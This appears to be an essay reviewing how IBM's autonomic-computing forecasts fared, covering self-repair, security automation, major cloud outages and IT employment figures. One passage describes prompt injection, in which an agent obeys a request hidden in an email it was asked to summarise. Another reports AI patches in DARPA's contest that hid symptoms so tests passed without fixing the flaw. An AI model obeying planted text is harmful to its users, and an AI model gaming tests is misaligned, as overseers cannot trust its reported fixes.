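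Most published figures on how well commercial products work come from the companies selling them. Researchers have tested academic methods more openly, and the results are poor. In 2025 Fang and colleagues found that simple rules did as well as or better than leading methods on four widely used sets of test failures, which suggests that the tests were too easy. They then built a harder set of 1,430 failures and tried 11 methods on it. On average, a method's first guess at the cause was right 21% of the time, and the best was right 37% of the time. At that accuracy, a tool can help an engineer decide where to look first, but installing patches based on its diagnosis would be reckless.

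Facebook had more success with the narrower problem of hardware failure. *Hardware Remediation at Scale* describes how the company used machine learning to deal with new kinds of failure. Hardware is easier because a fleet contains thousands of similar machines, so the same failures recur and there are few repairs to choose from.

The forecast that software would detect faults and restore service has largely come true for companies that designed their systems for it. IBM described software that would find the cause of a bug, choose a patch and install it without help, but this was rare before language models.

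### The promise of 100 percent availability

Horn imagined a future computing provider that would guarantee 100% availability to customers who needed it. According to Fox, well-managed servers at the time achieved between 99% and 99.9%, or 8 to 80 hours of downtime a year.

In its standard agreement for rented servers, Amazon promises 99.99% availability each month, which allows about four minutes of downtime, but only to customers who spread their servers across at least two separate groups of data centres. For a single server it promises 99.5%, which allows more than three and a half hours. Most of the difference therefore comes from running a spare copy elsewhere, which the customer pays for.

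Horn's caption was right about what providers would be willing to sell, since some do guarantee 100% uptime. Amazon and Microsoft both offer it for their domain name services, which translate website names into network addresses. These services are unusually easy to keep running because the data is small, providers can copy it all over the world and any one of several servers can answer. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, promises its business customers 100% uptime.

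The forecast was wrong if it meant that services would never fail. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare disrupted much of its traffic for about three hours. A month earlier, problems in Amazon's oldest group of data centres had lasted about 15 hours. A customer who was down for all 15 hours had at most 99.83% availability for the year, which is within the range Fox gave in 2002.

When a provider misses its guaranteed availability, it normally gives the customer a credit against the bill. Under Amazon's agreement for rented servers, a customer whose service was available for 98% of a month gets a 30% credit, which may be far less than the customer lost in sales. The guarantees cover only the provider's own service, so they don't help a shop that takes itself offline with a faulty update.

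## Self-protection against attack

IBM forecast that computer systems would detect, anticipate and repel attacks by themselves. In IBM's manifesto, Horn named viruses and intrusions by hackers as the threats. In 2001, intrusion-detection software could already raise an alarm, but a security expert then had to analyse the problem and repair the system. Horn expected networks to keep growing and attacks to become more likely, and concluded that "there won't be enough experts to handle each incident."

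For viruses, Horn could cite a technology that already worked without experts most of the time.

### IBM's digital immune system

David Chess suggested a "digital immune system" at IBM in 1991. Bussa traced its later development in *The Future of Fighting Viruses*. Symantec licensed the technology in 1999 and began selling it in its Norton AntiVirus software in October 2000, a year before the manifesto.

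In *Blueprint for a computer immune system*, Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues (1997) expected viruses to spread much faster on the internet. At the time, human experts analysed each new virus and wrote instructions for detecting and removing it, which was fast enough while viruses took months to spread around the world. The paper argued that once viruses could spread without human help, the response would also have to be automatic.

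The system worked in five steps:

1. *Capture.* Antivirus software on a PC looks for signs of an unknown virus, such as an unexplained change to a program. It sends an encrypted copy of the suspicious file to the company's administrator, who can check it for confidential material or let the system forward it automatically.
2. *Screen.* Intermediate servers compare the file with known viruses and with files the analysis centre has already examined. During an outbreak, this keeps thousands of identical reports from overwhelming the centre.
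3. *Analyse.* Computers at the centre run the file in isolation, alongside decoy programs for it to infect. They compare the decoys before and after to find out what the virus added.
4. *Derive a cure.* The software picks a signature, a short string of bytes that appears in every infected decoy but is very unlikely to appear in ordinary programs. It also writes instructions for removing the virus, then tests the cure on the decoys and checks the signature against a large collection of clean programs.
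5. *Distribute.* The centre sends the cure to the PC that reported the virus, and then to other computers that may need it.

If the analysis ran into trouble, a human expert took over. In IBM's prototype, the analysis usually took less than two minutes for viruses that infected programs and about five for those that infected documents. Detection was the weak point, because the software on the PC detected about 99% of new program viruses that could spread successfully but only 65% of new document viruses.

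A virus dies out if software removes it faster than it spreads. Suppose an infected computer passes a virus to two others a day. The outbreak grows if each computer stays infected for a full day, but shrinks if software cleans each one within ten hours, because each then infects an average of 0.8 others.

Some attacks soon spread too fast even for an automated immune system. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Kephart and colleagues had estimated that delivering a cure to 1,000 PCs in one company would take up to half an hour, and that protecting customers elsewhere would take hours. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before Slammer appeared. Installing it automatically would have done more good than any immune system that waited for the first infection.

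### What became routine

Automatic patching became normal on personal devices. Google's Chrome browser has updated itself in the background since 2008, and Windows 10, released in 2015, installed security updates on home computers by default and made them hard for owners to refuse. Most people now get patches without knowing what the patches fix, much as Horn imagined.

Antivirus software also kept the immune system's central analysis but made it much faster. When Microsoft Defender finds an unfamiliar file, it can hold the file for up to ten seconds by default while Microsoft's servers check whether it is safe. Once the servers identify a malicious file on one customer's computer, they can block it on everyone else's.

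Automatic blocking is most impressive against floods of traffic meant to knock a website offline. In September 2025 Cloudflare's software stopped one that peaked at 22.2 terabits per second and lasted about 40 seconds. That would have left an operator almost no time to respond, which supports Horn's argument that some decisions come too fast for people.

### What still depends on people

Companies patch their systems much more slowly than home users do. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches looked at flaws in equipment on the edge of company networks, such as firewalls and remote-access devices. Companies had completely fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and the median fix took 32 days. One reason is that a patch can break other software or require downtime, the same problem Kephart raised with his example of patching every four months.

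The same report covered 12,195 confirmed breaches and found that attackers got in through a software flaw in 20% of them. Many of the others began with stolen passwords or deceived employees, which patches don't prevent. IBM's own 2025 study of breached companies found that the companies took an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, the shortest time in nine years. That average excludes breaches that companies never discovered and attacks that software stopped at once.

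Horn's warning about experts is harder to assess. ISC2, an association of security professionals, estimated in 2024 that 5.5 million people worked in the field worldwide and that organisations needed another 4.8 million. The second figure was based largely on what organisations thought they needed, not on a count of vacancies, and ISC2 left it out of its 2025 study. Horn's figure of 200 million IT workers has the same weakness. Still, complaints of a shortage lasted longer in security than in any other part of Horn's programme, even though software now handles most attacks without an expert looking at them.

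### An opponent that adapts

The other three self-management functions deal with problems that don't adapt to countermeasures. Disks don't start failing in new ways because engineers have learned to replace them, and demand for a website doesn't rise to mislead the software that sets the number of servers. If software repairs 99.7% of faults in network switches this year, it will probably do about as well next year.

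Attackers look for the cases that software misses. Suppose a system blocks 99.9% of attempts to break in. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63. The attacker can then use the same method against other companies with the same system. A high success rate is therefore much weaker evidence of good security than of good repair, and it can fall without any change to the system.

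Attackers can also use the programs that defenders use to find flaws, and a published patch gives them a clue about what was wrong. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first attacks on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Mandiant counted only flaws that attackers used, so its figure is not directly comparable with Verizon's 32 days, but it suggests that many companies install patches after the attacks have started.

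The obvious defense is to have software find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. DARPA, the American military research agency, has held two contests to test whether software can do this.

### Machines that find and fix flaws

Seven computer systems competed without human help in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. Each had to find flaws in the same unfamiliar programs, repair its own copies and demonstrate the flaws in rivals' copies. A system lost points if its repairs made a program slow or unreliable. Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won $2 million. It then came last in a contest against human teams.

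The programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge were artificially simple. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, described the earlier contest as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software and gave teams access to large language models. The organisers planted flaws in the software, most of them newly written so that the models could not have memorised the answers. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 planted flaws in the semifinal and patched 15. They also found one real bug, in the widely used database SQLite3.

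*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the August 2025 final using the organisers' records and all seven finalists' code. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help and had to deal with 63 planted flaws. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A patch earned up to six points, while proof that a flaw existed earned up to two, because a patch saves developers more work. Late answers lost up to half their value, and a high proportion of wrong answers reduced a team's score.

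Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68% of the total), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, with 11 patched, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. CyberScoop noted that the 11 patches in the initial count were all for Java programs, which left the six real flaws in C programs unpatched.

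DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be as small as judging whether a bug report was correct. Total spending was $359,000, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That is about $8,300 for each planted flaw that the teams patched. That figure overstates what one efficient system would cost, because the seven teams often worked on the same flaws.

Scores depended mainly on whether a system kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits and the third-placed team, Theori, were competitive early on but then stopped scoring, probably because one large program took up about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's system ran out of memory on its central machine and never recovered. These systems were built to protect other software but couldn't recover from their own faults, and the rules kept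 out the operators who could have restarted them.

Patch quality is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and to a minimal patching agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. Experts then reviewed every patch that passed the automatic tests, and rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the minimal agent's. Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the cause. Others fixed the flaw but broke something else, including one that made an image program produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

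Trail of Bits and Team Atlanta did better, but 16% to 21% of their patches were still wrong. These systems date from 2025, and newer models are much more capable, but they still need a reliable test. IBM's accounting system could safely reverse a bad upgrade because a test caught the wrong sums. Here the tests passed patches that experts rejected, and a security patch that only hides the symptom may leave the flaw open to attack.

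### Proving that software is safe

A mathematical proof can cover far more cases than a test. Developers often check software by *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Even a 100-byte input has 256^100 possible values, so no fuzzer can try them all, but a proof can show that none of them causes a crash.

Such proofs used to take experts years. But in October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in these methods. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it found, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reported that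 the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

No person could read 180 million lines of proof, and no one needs to, because a small program called a proof checker examines every step. Kleppmann (2025) had explained in *Prediction* that this makes language models well suited to writing proofs. If the model produces an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. The patches in DARPA's contest did not undergo a check this strict.

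The checker guarantees only the exact statement that somebody chose to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic's proofs cover only 239 test programs built from the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. About a week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86.

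Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argued that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove. Proving that a medical website can't crash, for example, doesn't prevent it from showing one patient's records to another. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) dealt with such flaws, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect them. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. But somebody still has to decide what the unwritten rules are, just as IBM's customers would have had to write policies.

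Everyday practice was still far from software with proofs. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would act before the fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

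AI therefore helped defenders find the flaws first, as DARPA had hoped. But a fix protects a website only after its owner installs it, and some owners had to take emergency measures in the meantime.

### When protection causes the damage

Fast automatic updates are also risky. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches for attacks on companies' computers. The update was a data file describing suspicious behaviour. It used 21 pieces of information where the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. A bug in CrowdStrike's program for checking such files had let this one through.

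CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file from them one at a time. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike's customers took ten days to get about 99% of their computers running Falcon again.

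IBM's accounting example had two safeguards, testing the upgrade and returning to the old version. Neither works if an upgrade disables the computer that has to carry them out. Kephart and colleagues had recognized in 1997 that protective software could harm the computers it protected, and they compared false alarms to autoimmune disease.

CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the file to a small share of computers first. If only 1% of the 8.5 million had received it, 85,000 would have crashed. The company had been sending these files to everyone at once because a delay leaves customers exposed to new attacks, but it has since adopted gradual releases. The right speed depends on whether an attack or a faulty update is more likely to do serious harm in the next hour, which nobody knows in advance.

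### Persuading the software

In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess also foresaw that an attacker might get a self-managing system to work for them instead of disabling it. Someone who altered a system's high-level policies would have much more power than someone who broke into a single server, because the system would carry out the new policies everywhere. Kephart and Chess thought that computer security might need a new subfield to prevent "the fraudulent persuasion of autonomic elements".

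This was an unusual concern in 2003, when most software could not be persuaded to do things. The closest modern equivalent is *prompt injection*, in which an AI agent reads text, such as a web page or an email, and treats part of it as an instruction. For example, an agent asked to summarise someone's messages might obey a request hidden in one of them. The agent may have no fault in the ordinary sense and may carry out the attacker's request competently.

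Kephart and Chess imagined policies as formal statements that a system would store separately from its data, so a company could protect them with passwords and signatures. A language model, by contrast, receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as text, and has to determine which parts to follow. An attacker can therefore give the agent instructions without access to its policies, by placing them in something it will read.

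Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. It advised them to limit the damage instead, for example by restricting what an agent can do after it reads text from an outsider.

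## Outages caused by the automation itself

Self-managing systems can do a lot of damage even when nobody is attacking them. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess warned that such systems would make human errors rarer but "greatly magnify the consequences" of mistakes in the goals people gave them. They also expected these mistakes to be very hard to trace, because a policy affects a system only indirectly, through many smaller decisions that software makes.

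Suppose operators change a setting on 100 servers by hand and get it wrong 1% of the time. On average, each change breaks one server, and the other 99 carry its load. If an operator instead makes the change once, software copies it to all 100 servers, and better checking cuts the error rate to one change in 1,000, the average number of broken servers per change falls from 1 to 0.1. But when a change goes wrong, all 100 servers fail together and the service stops.

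### How Amazon's software deleted a live address

Late on 19 October 2025, programs lost contact with DynamoDB, a database run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB and failed too. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) and gets back the network addresses of *load balancers*, which spread requests across many servers. The set of available load balancers changes constantly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025), services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so Amazon automated updating them.

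It split the job between two programs. The Planner checks the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan for where each name should point. The Enactor applies the plan to the DNS. Amazon runs three independent Enactors in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor picked up a plan, confirmed that it was newer than the plan in use, and began updating names one at a time. Unusual delays slowed it down.
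2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans. The second Enactor picked up the newest and quickly applied it to every name.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name and replaced the new plan there with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan that the first Enactor had just put into use.
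5. This removed every network address from DynamoDB's main record, so programs that looked up the name had nothing to connect to.

The bug was a *race condition*, which appears only when events happen in a particular order. A single Enactor could not have caused it. Running three protected Amazon if one stopped working, but it also let a slow Enactor undo another's work.

The software couldn't repair the record either. Without the active plan, Amazon's Enactors could not apply any new plan, whereas a Kubernetes controller can resume from whatever state it finds. Engineers had to fix the problem by hand. They traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after it began. By 1:15 they had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed to finish the work, and by 2:25 they had restored all the records. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as their computers discarded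 stored copies of the empty record.

### Why recovery took twelve more hours

Other AWS services did not fully recover until 2:20 that afternoon, so more than four-fifths of the outage came after engineers had fixed the original fault.

The biggest problem was in EC2, which rents out virtual servers. Its management software holds a *lease* on each physical machine, a temporary claim that it has to keep renewing, and renewal depends on DynamoDB. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but the leases gradually expired, and EC2 can't start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease.

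When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that the attempts timed out before they finished, and the software queued more attempts. Suppose it can handle 100 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. A queue of 400 clears in time. In a queue of 10,000, the last request waits 100 minutes, so nearly all expire and join the queue again. The software can then be busy all the time and make no progress, a condition AWS called "congestive collapse".

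AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other remedies, engineers limited new requests and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

New virtual servers could now start, but a second backlog delayed their network settings until 10:36. During that time, many of them failed the load balancers' health checks, though nothing was wrong with them. Software removed them from service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which triggered automatic failover and took more working capacity out of service. At 9:36 engineers turned automatic failover off, and the connection errors stopped.

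The data-analysis service Redshift took the longest to recover. Its software tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired, but it couldn't get new servers, and the unfinished replacements left some customers' databases unusable. Operators restored the last of these databases more than 28 hours after the outage began.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition, and promised new tests of how EC2 recovers its leases. Kephart and Chess had warned that building test systems as large and complex as real ones would be virtually impossible, which helps explain why engineers first saw this collapse during a real outage.

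### One change applied everywhere at once

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 came closest to what Kephart and Chess had predicted, because it began with a faulty policy. Ventrata, a customer, reproduces Google's full report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). A program called Service Control checks requests to Google Cloud against policies, such as limits on how much each customer can use. In May, Google added code for a new kind of check and released it one region at a time. No policy used the new check yet, so the faulty part never ran during the release.

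On 12 June a policy change was made with some fields accidentally left blank. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region when it read the blank fields. OpenAI and Shopify were among the companies affected, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

Google had released the program gradually, but it sent out the data that triggered the bug all at once. Cloudflare had the same weakness. Every five minutes, its software builds a file of traits that help distinguish bots from human visitors and sends it to every machine in the network. Cloudflare (2025) explained that on 18 November engineers changed the permissions on a database, after which the query that built the file began returning duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits. The duplicates pushed it past 200, the most that the software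 reading it could accept, and the software crashed. An older version of the software kept running but gave every visitor the score of a bot, so some customers' websites blocked real people.

In February 2026 Cloudflare accidentally withdrew internet routes belonging to its customers (Tuber and Trumic, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, 2026). According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), the company had automated a clean-up job because doing it by hand was dangerous. The software was supposed to request a list of address blocks marked for deletion, but a bug caused the server to return every block. The task withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those in the service (Haranas, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, 2026). An operator working by hand might have removed the wrong block, but would probably have noticed the mistake long before removing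 1,100.

Google responded to its outage by promising to copy such data in stages. Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration gradually, monitors the results and reverses a bad change. Both remedies slow updates, which is a drawback when a file describes new attacks, as the one in the CrowdStrike failure did.

Gradual release also misses bugs that appear only under unusual conditions. On 12 November 2026 most users of Microsoft's Exchange Online lost access to email. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reported that one of the causes was a software fix that Microsoft had been rolling out for more than three months without visible harm. Microsoft (2026) found that servers failed only when three conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same servers, and North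 American use was at its peak. The service then automatically redistributed traffic, which added work for the servers still running. The disruption lasted nearly 24 hours.

### Software acting on wrong information

Amazon's first Enactor relied on a check whose result was out of date by the time it mattered. A power failure at one of Google's London data centres in October 2026 involved a similar mistake, with a sensor in the wrong place. According to Google Cloud (2026), the site normally had two electricity feeds, A and B, but staff had disconnected B for repairs. At 6:53 a.m. on 20 October, an underground cable fault cut off A.

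Batteries could run the site for about five minutes, and a controller should have started the diesel generators in that time. But the controller measured B's voltage on the supply side of the open circuit breaker, where the line was still live. It therefore registered a healthy supply and never started the generators. A standby controller didn't start them either, because it ran the same logic and used the same sensors.

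Staff tried to switch the power supply remotely, but the controller blocked them because of the same false reading. They connected a standby supply at 7:54, almost an hour after the batteries had run out. Most customers' services were back by 1:08 that afternoon. Google has since had the site's staff practise the manual procedure twice per shift.

A cable fault started this outage, and the automation failed to prevent it and then hindered the repair. This differs from automation causing an outage by deleting a working address, though the two may have looked the same to customers.

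### Demand that overwhelms a recovering service

When a service fails, the programs that use it usually keep trying to reconnect. Once it returns, they may all connect at once and make it fail again. This happened to Google in June 2025. Engineers had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes, but in the larger regions so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they needed. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

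The usual remedy is *randomised exponential backoff*, in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt and varies the wait at random. If 1,000 programs each retry every second, the service gets 1,000 requests a second. That falls to about 31 if the programs keep doubling their waits until they average 32 seconds. Google admitted that Service Control lacked this feature.

Cloudflare had a smaller version of the problem. Ten minutes after it sent out a good file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard where customers manage their accounts for 50 minutes.

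A flood of connection attempts grounded US flights in November 2026. Hochstein (2026) noted in *Incidents in the news* that 1,000 attempts every four or five seconds had saturated a Federal Aviation Administration network. The agency suspected that a new router in Arkansas had triggered the attempts.

### Repair tools that failed too

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 is the best-known case of engineers losing the tools they needed. Facebook (2021) traced it to the system that manages capacity on its backbone, the network connecting its data centres. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure that capacity disconnected all the data centres. Facebook's software for catching dangerous commands failed to stop it because of a bug, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*.

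Automation then made the failure worse. According to Communications of the ACM, Facebook's DNS servers could not reach the data centres, so they withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to find them. This is sensible when one server has a bad connection, since users can go to another. But all the servers had lost contact at once, so they all withdrew their routes, even though they were still working.

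The failure also hit Facebook's internal tools for managing its infrastructure, according to Converge Digest's *Facebook hit by 6 hour outage*. Employees couldn't get into their offices because the security login depended on Facebook's own systems. The outage lasted six to seven hours.

Later outages had milder versions of this problem. Google took about an hour to post its first notice in June 2025 because the status page had gone down too. Some customers got no warning because their monitoring also ran on Google Cloud. In February 2026 the hosting service Laravel Cloud tried to restore its own routes through Cloudflare's dashboard, but Laravel (2026) reported that the routes were locked as "withdrawn" and only Cloudflare could unlock them.

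Backup systems can fail in less obvious ways. During Amazon's outage, its customer support site switched to another region as planned, but a system for checking accounts returned wrong answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers. If the system had returned errors, the site would have ignored it. The payroll software company Workday had a worse problem in November 2026, when, according to Hochstein, services at its disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and made the data inconsistent.

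### How hard the mistakes were to trace

Kephart and Chess expected policy errors to be very difficult both to trace and to correct. In the three outages with detailed timelines, finding the cause was the quicker part:

| Outage | Time to identify the cause | Time to fix it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 | 50 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14½ hours |
| Google, June 2025 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one large region |
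| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 2 hours 10 minutes | About 3 hours | About 5 hours 40 minutes |

Cloudflare took longest to find the cause because the symptoms kept changing. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so for a while the software produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database ran the query. The network repeatedly recovered, then failed again a few minutes later. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down, by coincidence. Engineers suspected an attack and spent time looking for one.

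Kephart and Chess were right that automation would magnify mistakes, but they were warning about mistakes in goals, and only Google's outage began with a faulty policy. Amazon's software had the right goal, which was to point DynamoDB's name to working load balancers, but there was a mistake in the code meant to achieve it. Even at Google, the blank fields did so much damage only because a programmer had not written code to handle them. Checking policies more carefully, as Kephart and Chess recommended, would therefore have prevented only some of these outages.

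### Failures that nobody reports

These cases can't show that automation does more harm than good, because companies don't publish reports on outages that automation prevented. When Facebook's software repaired 99.7% of faults in its rack switches, customers had no reason to notice.

Google's report on the London power failure is a useful exception because it also covers what went right. Cloud Bigtable, a database, automatically moved customers who had paid for copies in other zones to those copies. Dataflow, which processes data, began sending new jobs elsewhere within about a minute. But the displaced work filled the neighbouring data centres, which caused problems for other services. Apigee, which manages connections between programs, returned errors for more than seven hours. It should have survived because its three copies of its data were meant to be in three different zones, but a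 scheduling mistake had put two of them in the zone that lost power.

A fair test would compare failures per change, or per server, with and without automation. Companies don't publish such figures, and nobody runs a service of Amazon's size by hand. A cruder measure is how often large outages happen. AWS promises a public report whenever a problem has broad impact and affects a significant percentage of a service, and it lists 18 reports since 2011. Eight date from 2011 to 2015, five from 2016 to 2020 and five from 2021 to 2025.

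Large outages at AWS therefore did not become more frequent as the company grew enormously. This is weak evidence that automation handles growth well, because the list doesn't separate outages by cause and AWS decides which ones count as significant. The number of outages is also a poor measure of total harm, since a failure affecting 20% of a service hits far more people now than it did in 2011.

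Clusters of outages are also easy to misread. Hochstein counted nine that made the news between 12 and 17 November 2026. Bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress that the outages were related to fixing security flaws. Hochstein found explicit reports of this in only one case, the NSA's own, where a patch for the PHP flaws found in October had slowed a classified network. No details of the cause were public for several others, including those at United Airlines and Marriott. Big outages can also have causes other than automation. Haranas's list for 2026 includes drone strikes on AWS data centres in the Middle East and a cooling failure in the United States.

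### Operator error in 2003 and now

In 2003, Ganek and Corbi cited the 40% estimate for operator error and listed the most common causes of outages from a survey of 1,867 people. For computer systems, these included operational errors and a lack of automated processes. For networks, they were mostly overload, and for databases, they included full disks. Ganek and Corbi thought well-designed automation could deal with many of these causes.

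Recent surveys don't show whether it did. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites 2026 figures from Splunk, a Cisco division that sells monitoring software. Splunk attributed 43% of downtime events to problems with networks and the IT environment, 30% to security incidents and 24% to application or infrastructure failures. These categories describe where a failure happened, and operator error isn't one of them. An outage caused by a mistyped router setting would presumably count as a network problem.

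The Uptime Institute, which surveys data centre operators, reported in 2022 that nearly 40% of organisations had suffered a major outage caused by human error in the previous three years. This can't be compared directly with the 2003 figure, because it is a share of organisations rather than a share of outages. If 100 organisations each had five major outages in three years, and 40 of those organisations had exactly one caused by human error, then 40% of organisations would have been affected, but human error would have caused only 40 of the 500 outages, or 8%.

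The meaning of "operator error" has also changed. Some outages still fit the old category. In July 2025 a mistake in a maintenance procedure disrupted one of Google's American regions, according to a notice copied in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*. But when Amazon's software deleted DynamoDB's address, the mistake was made by a programmer, who had perhaps years earlier written a check that ran only once. Researchers surveying outages would probably count that as a software failure. As software takes over more of the operators' work, the share of outages blamed on operators should fall even if people make just as many mistakes.

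## How many operators remained, and what their work became

IBM's warnings of a labour shortage by specific dates did not come true. Horn predicted in 2001 that demand for skilled IT workers would double within six years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, the US government's survey of employers, put employment in computer and mathematical occupations at 2.93 million, and by 2007 it had grown to only about 3.2 million. Demand also includes vacancies, but employers would have needed well over two million vacancies for demand to have doubled. Employment still hadn't doubled by May 2025, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 5.26 million, 79% more than in 2000.

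The reported shortage of a million IT administrators by 2006 was never plausible. American employers had 234,040 network and computer systems administrators and 108,000 database administrators in 2000, so a million vacancies would have been almost three times the number of people in those jobs. The number probably came from *The Digital Work Force*, a 1999 Department of Commerce report, which projected that the country would need more than 1.3 million new IT workers between 1996 and 2006. That projection covered programmers, systems analysts, and computer scientists and engineers. It was also a forecast of total hiring, including replacements for people who left, rather than of a shortage.

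Horn's other figure, 200 million IT workers for a billion internet users, is one worker for every five users. The United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people are now online. At Horn's ratio, that many users would require 1.26 billion IT workers, about a third of the world's employed people. Worldwide counts of IT workers are poor, but American figures give a rough upper limit. The United States has about 320 million internet users, or 61 for each person in a computer or mathematical occupation. If every country employed as many per internet user, the world would have about 100 million IT workers, a twelfth of the number Horn's ratio implies.

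The ratio was already far off in 2001, when about 143 million Americans were online, roughly 49 for each IT worker. Horn's unnamed sources must have assumed that each future user would need about ten times as much labour. Automation can't account for the missing billion workers, because users never required the labour it would have had to save.

Like Horn, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected fast growth. In December 2001 its *2002-03 Editions of the Occupational Outlook Handbook* projected that the number of system administrators would rise by 82% between 2000 and 2010, and database administrators by 66%. According to a later edition, *Network and Computer Systems Administrators*, there were 347,200 system administrators in 2010, an increase of about 52% from 2000. There were about 111,000 database administrators, hardly more than in 2000.

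### Three counts of system administrators

The Bureau counts system administrators in three ways, and the results differ by more than 100,000.

- The *household survey* asks people what they do for a living. FRED's *Employed full time*, a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives its yearly figures for full-time employees.
- The *employer survey* asks companies how many people they employ in each occupation. It includes part-time workers but leaves out the self-employed.
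- The *official outlook*, which the Bureau publishes with its ten-year projections, combines several sources and includes the self-employed.

| Year | Household survey | Employer survey | Official outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 144,000 | 234,040 | About 228,000 |
| 2002 | 185,000 | – | 251,000 |
| 2010 | 215,000 | – | 347,200 |
| 2011 | 221,000 | 341,800 | – |
| 2016 | 197,000 | – | 391,300 |
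| 2023 | 200,000 | 323,020 | – |
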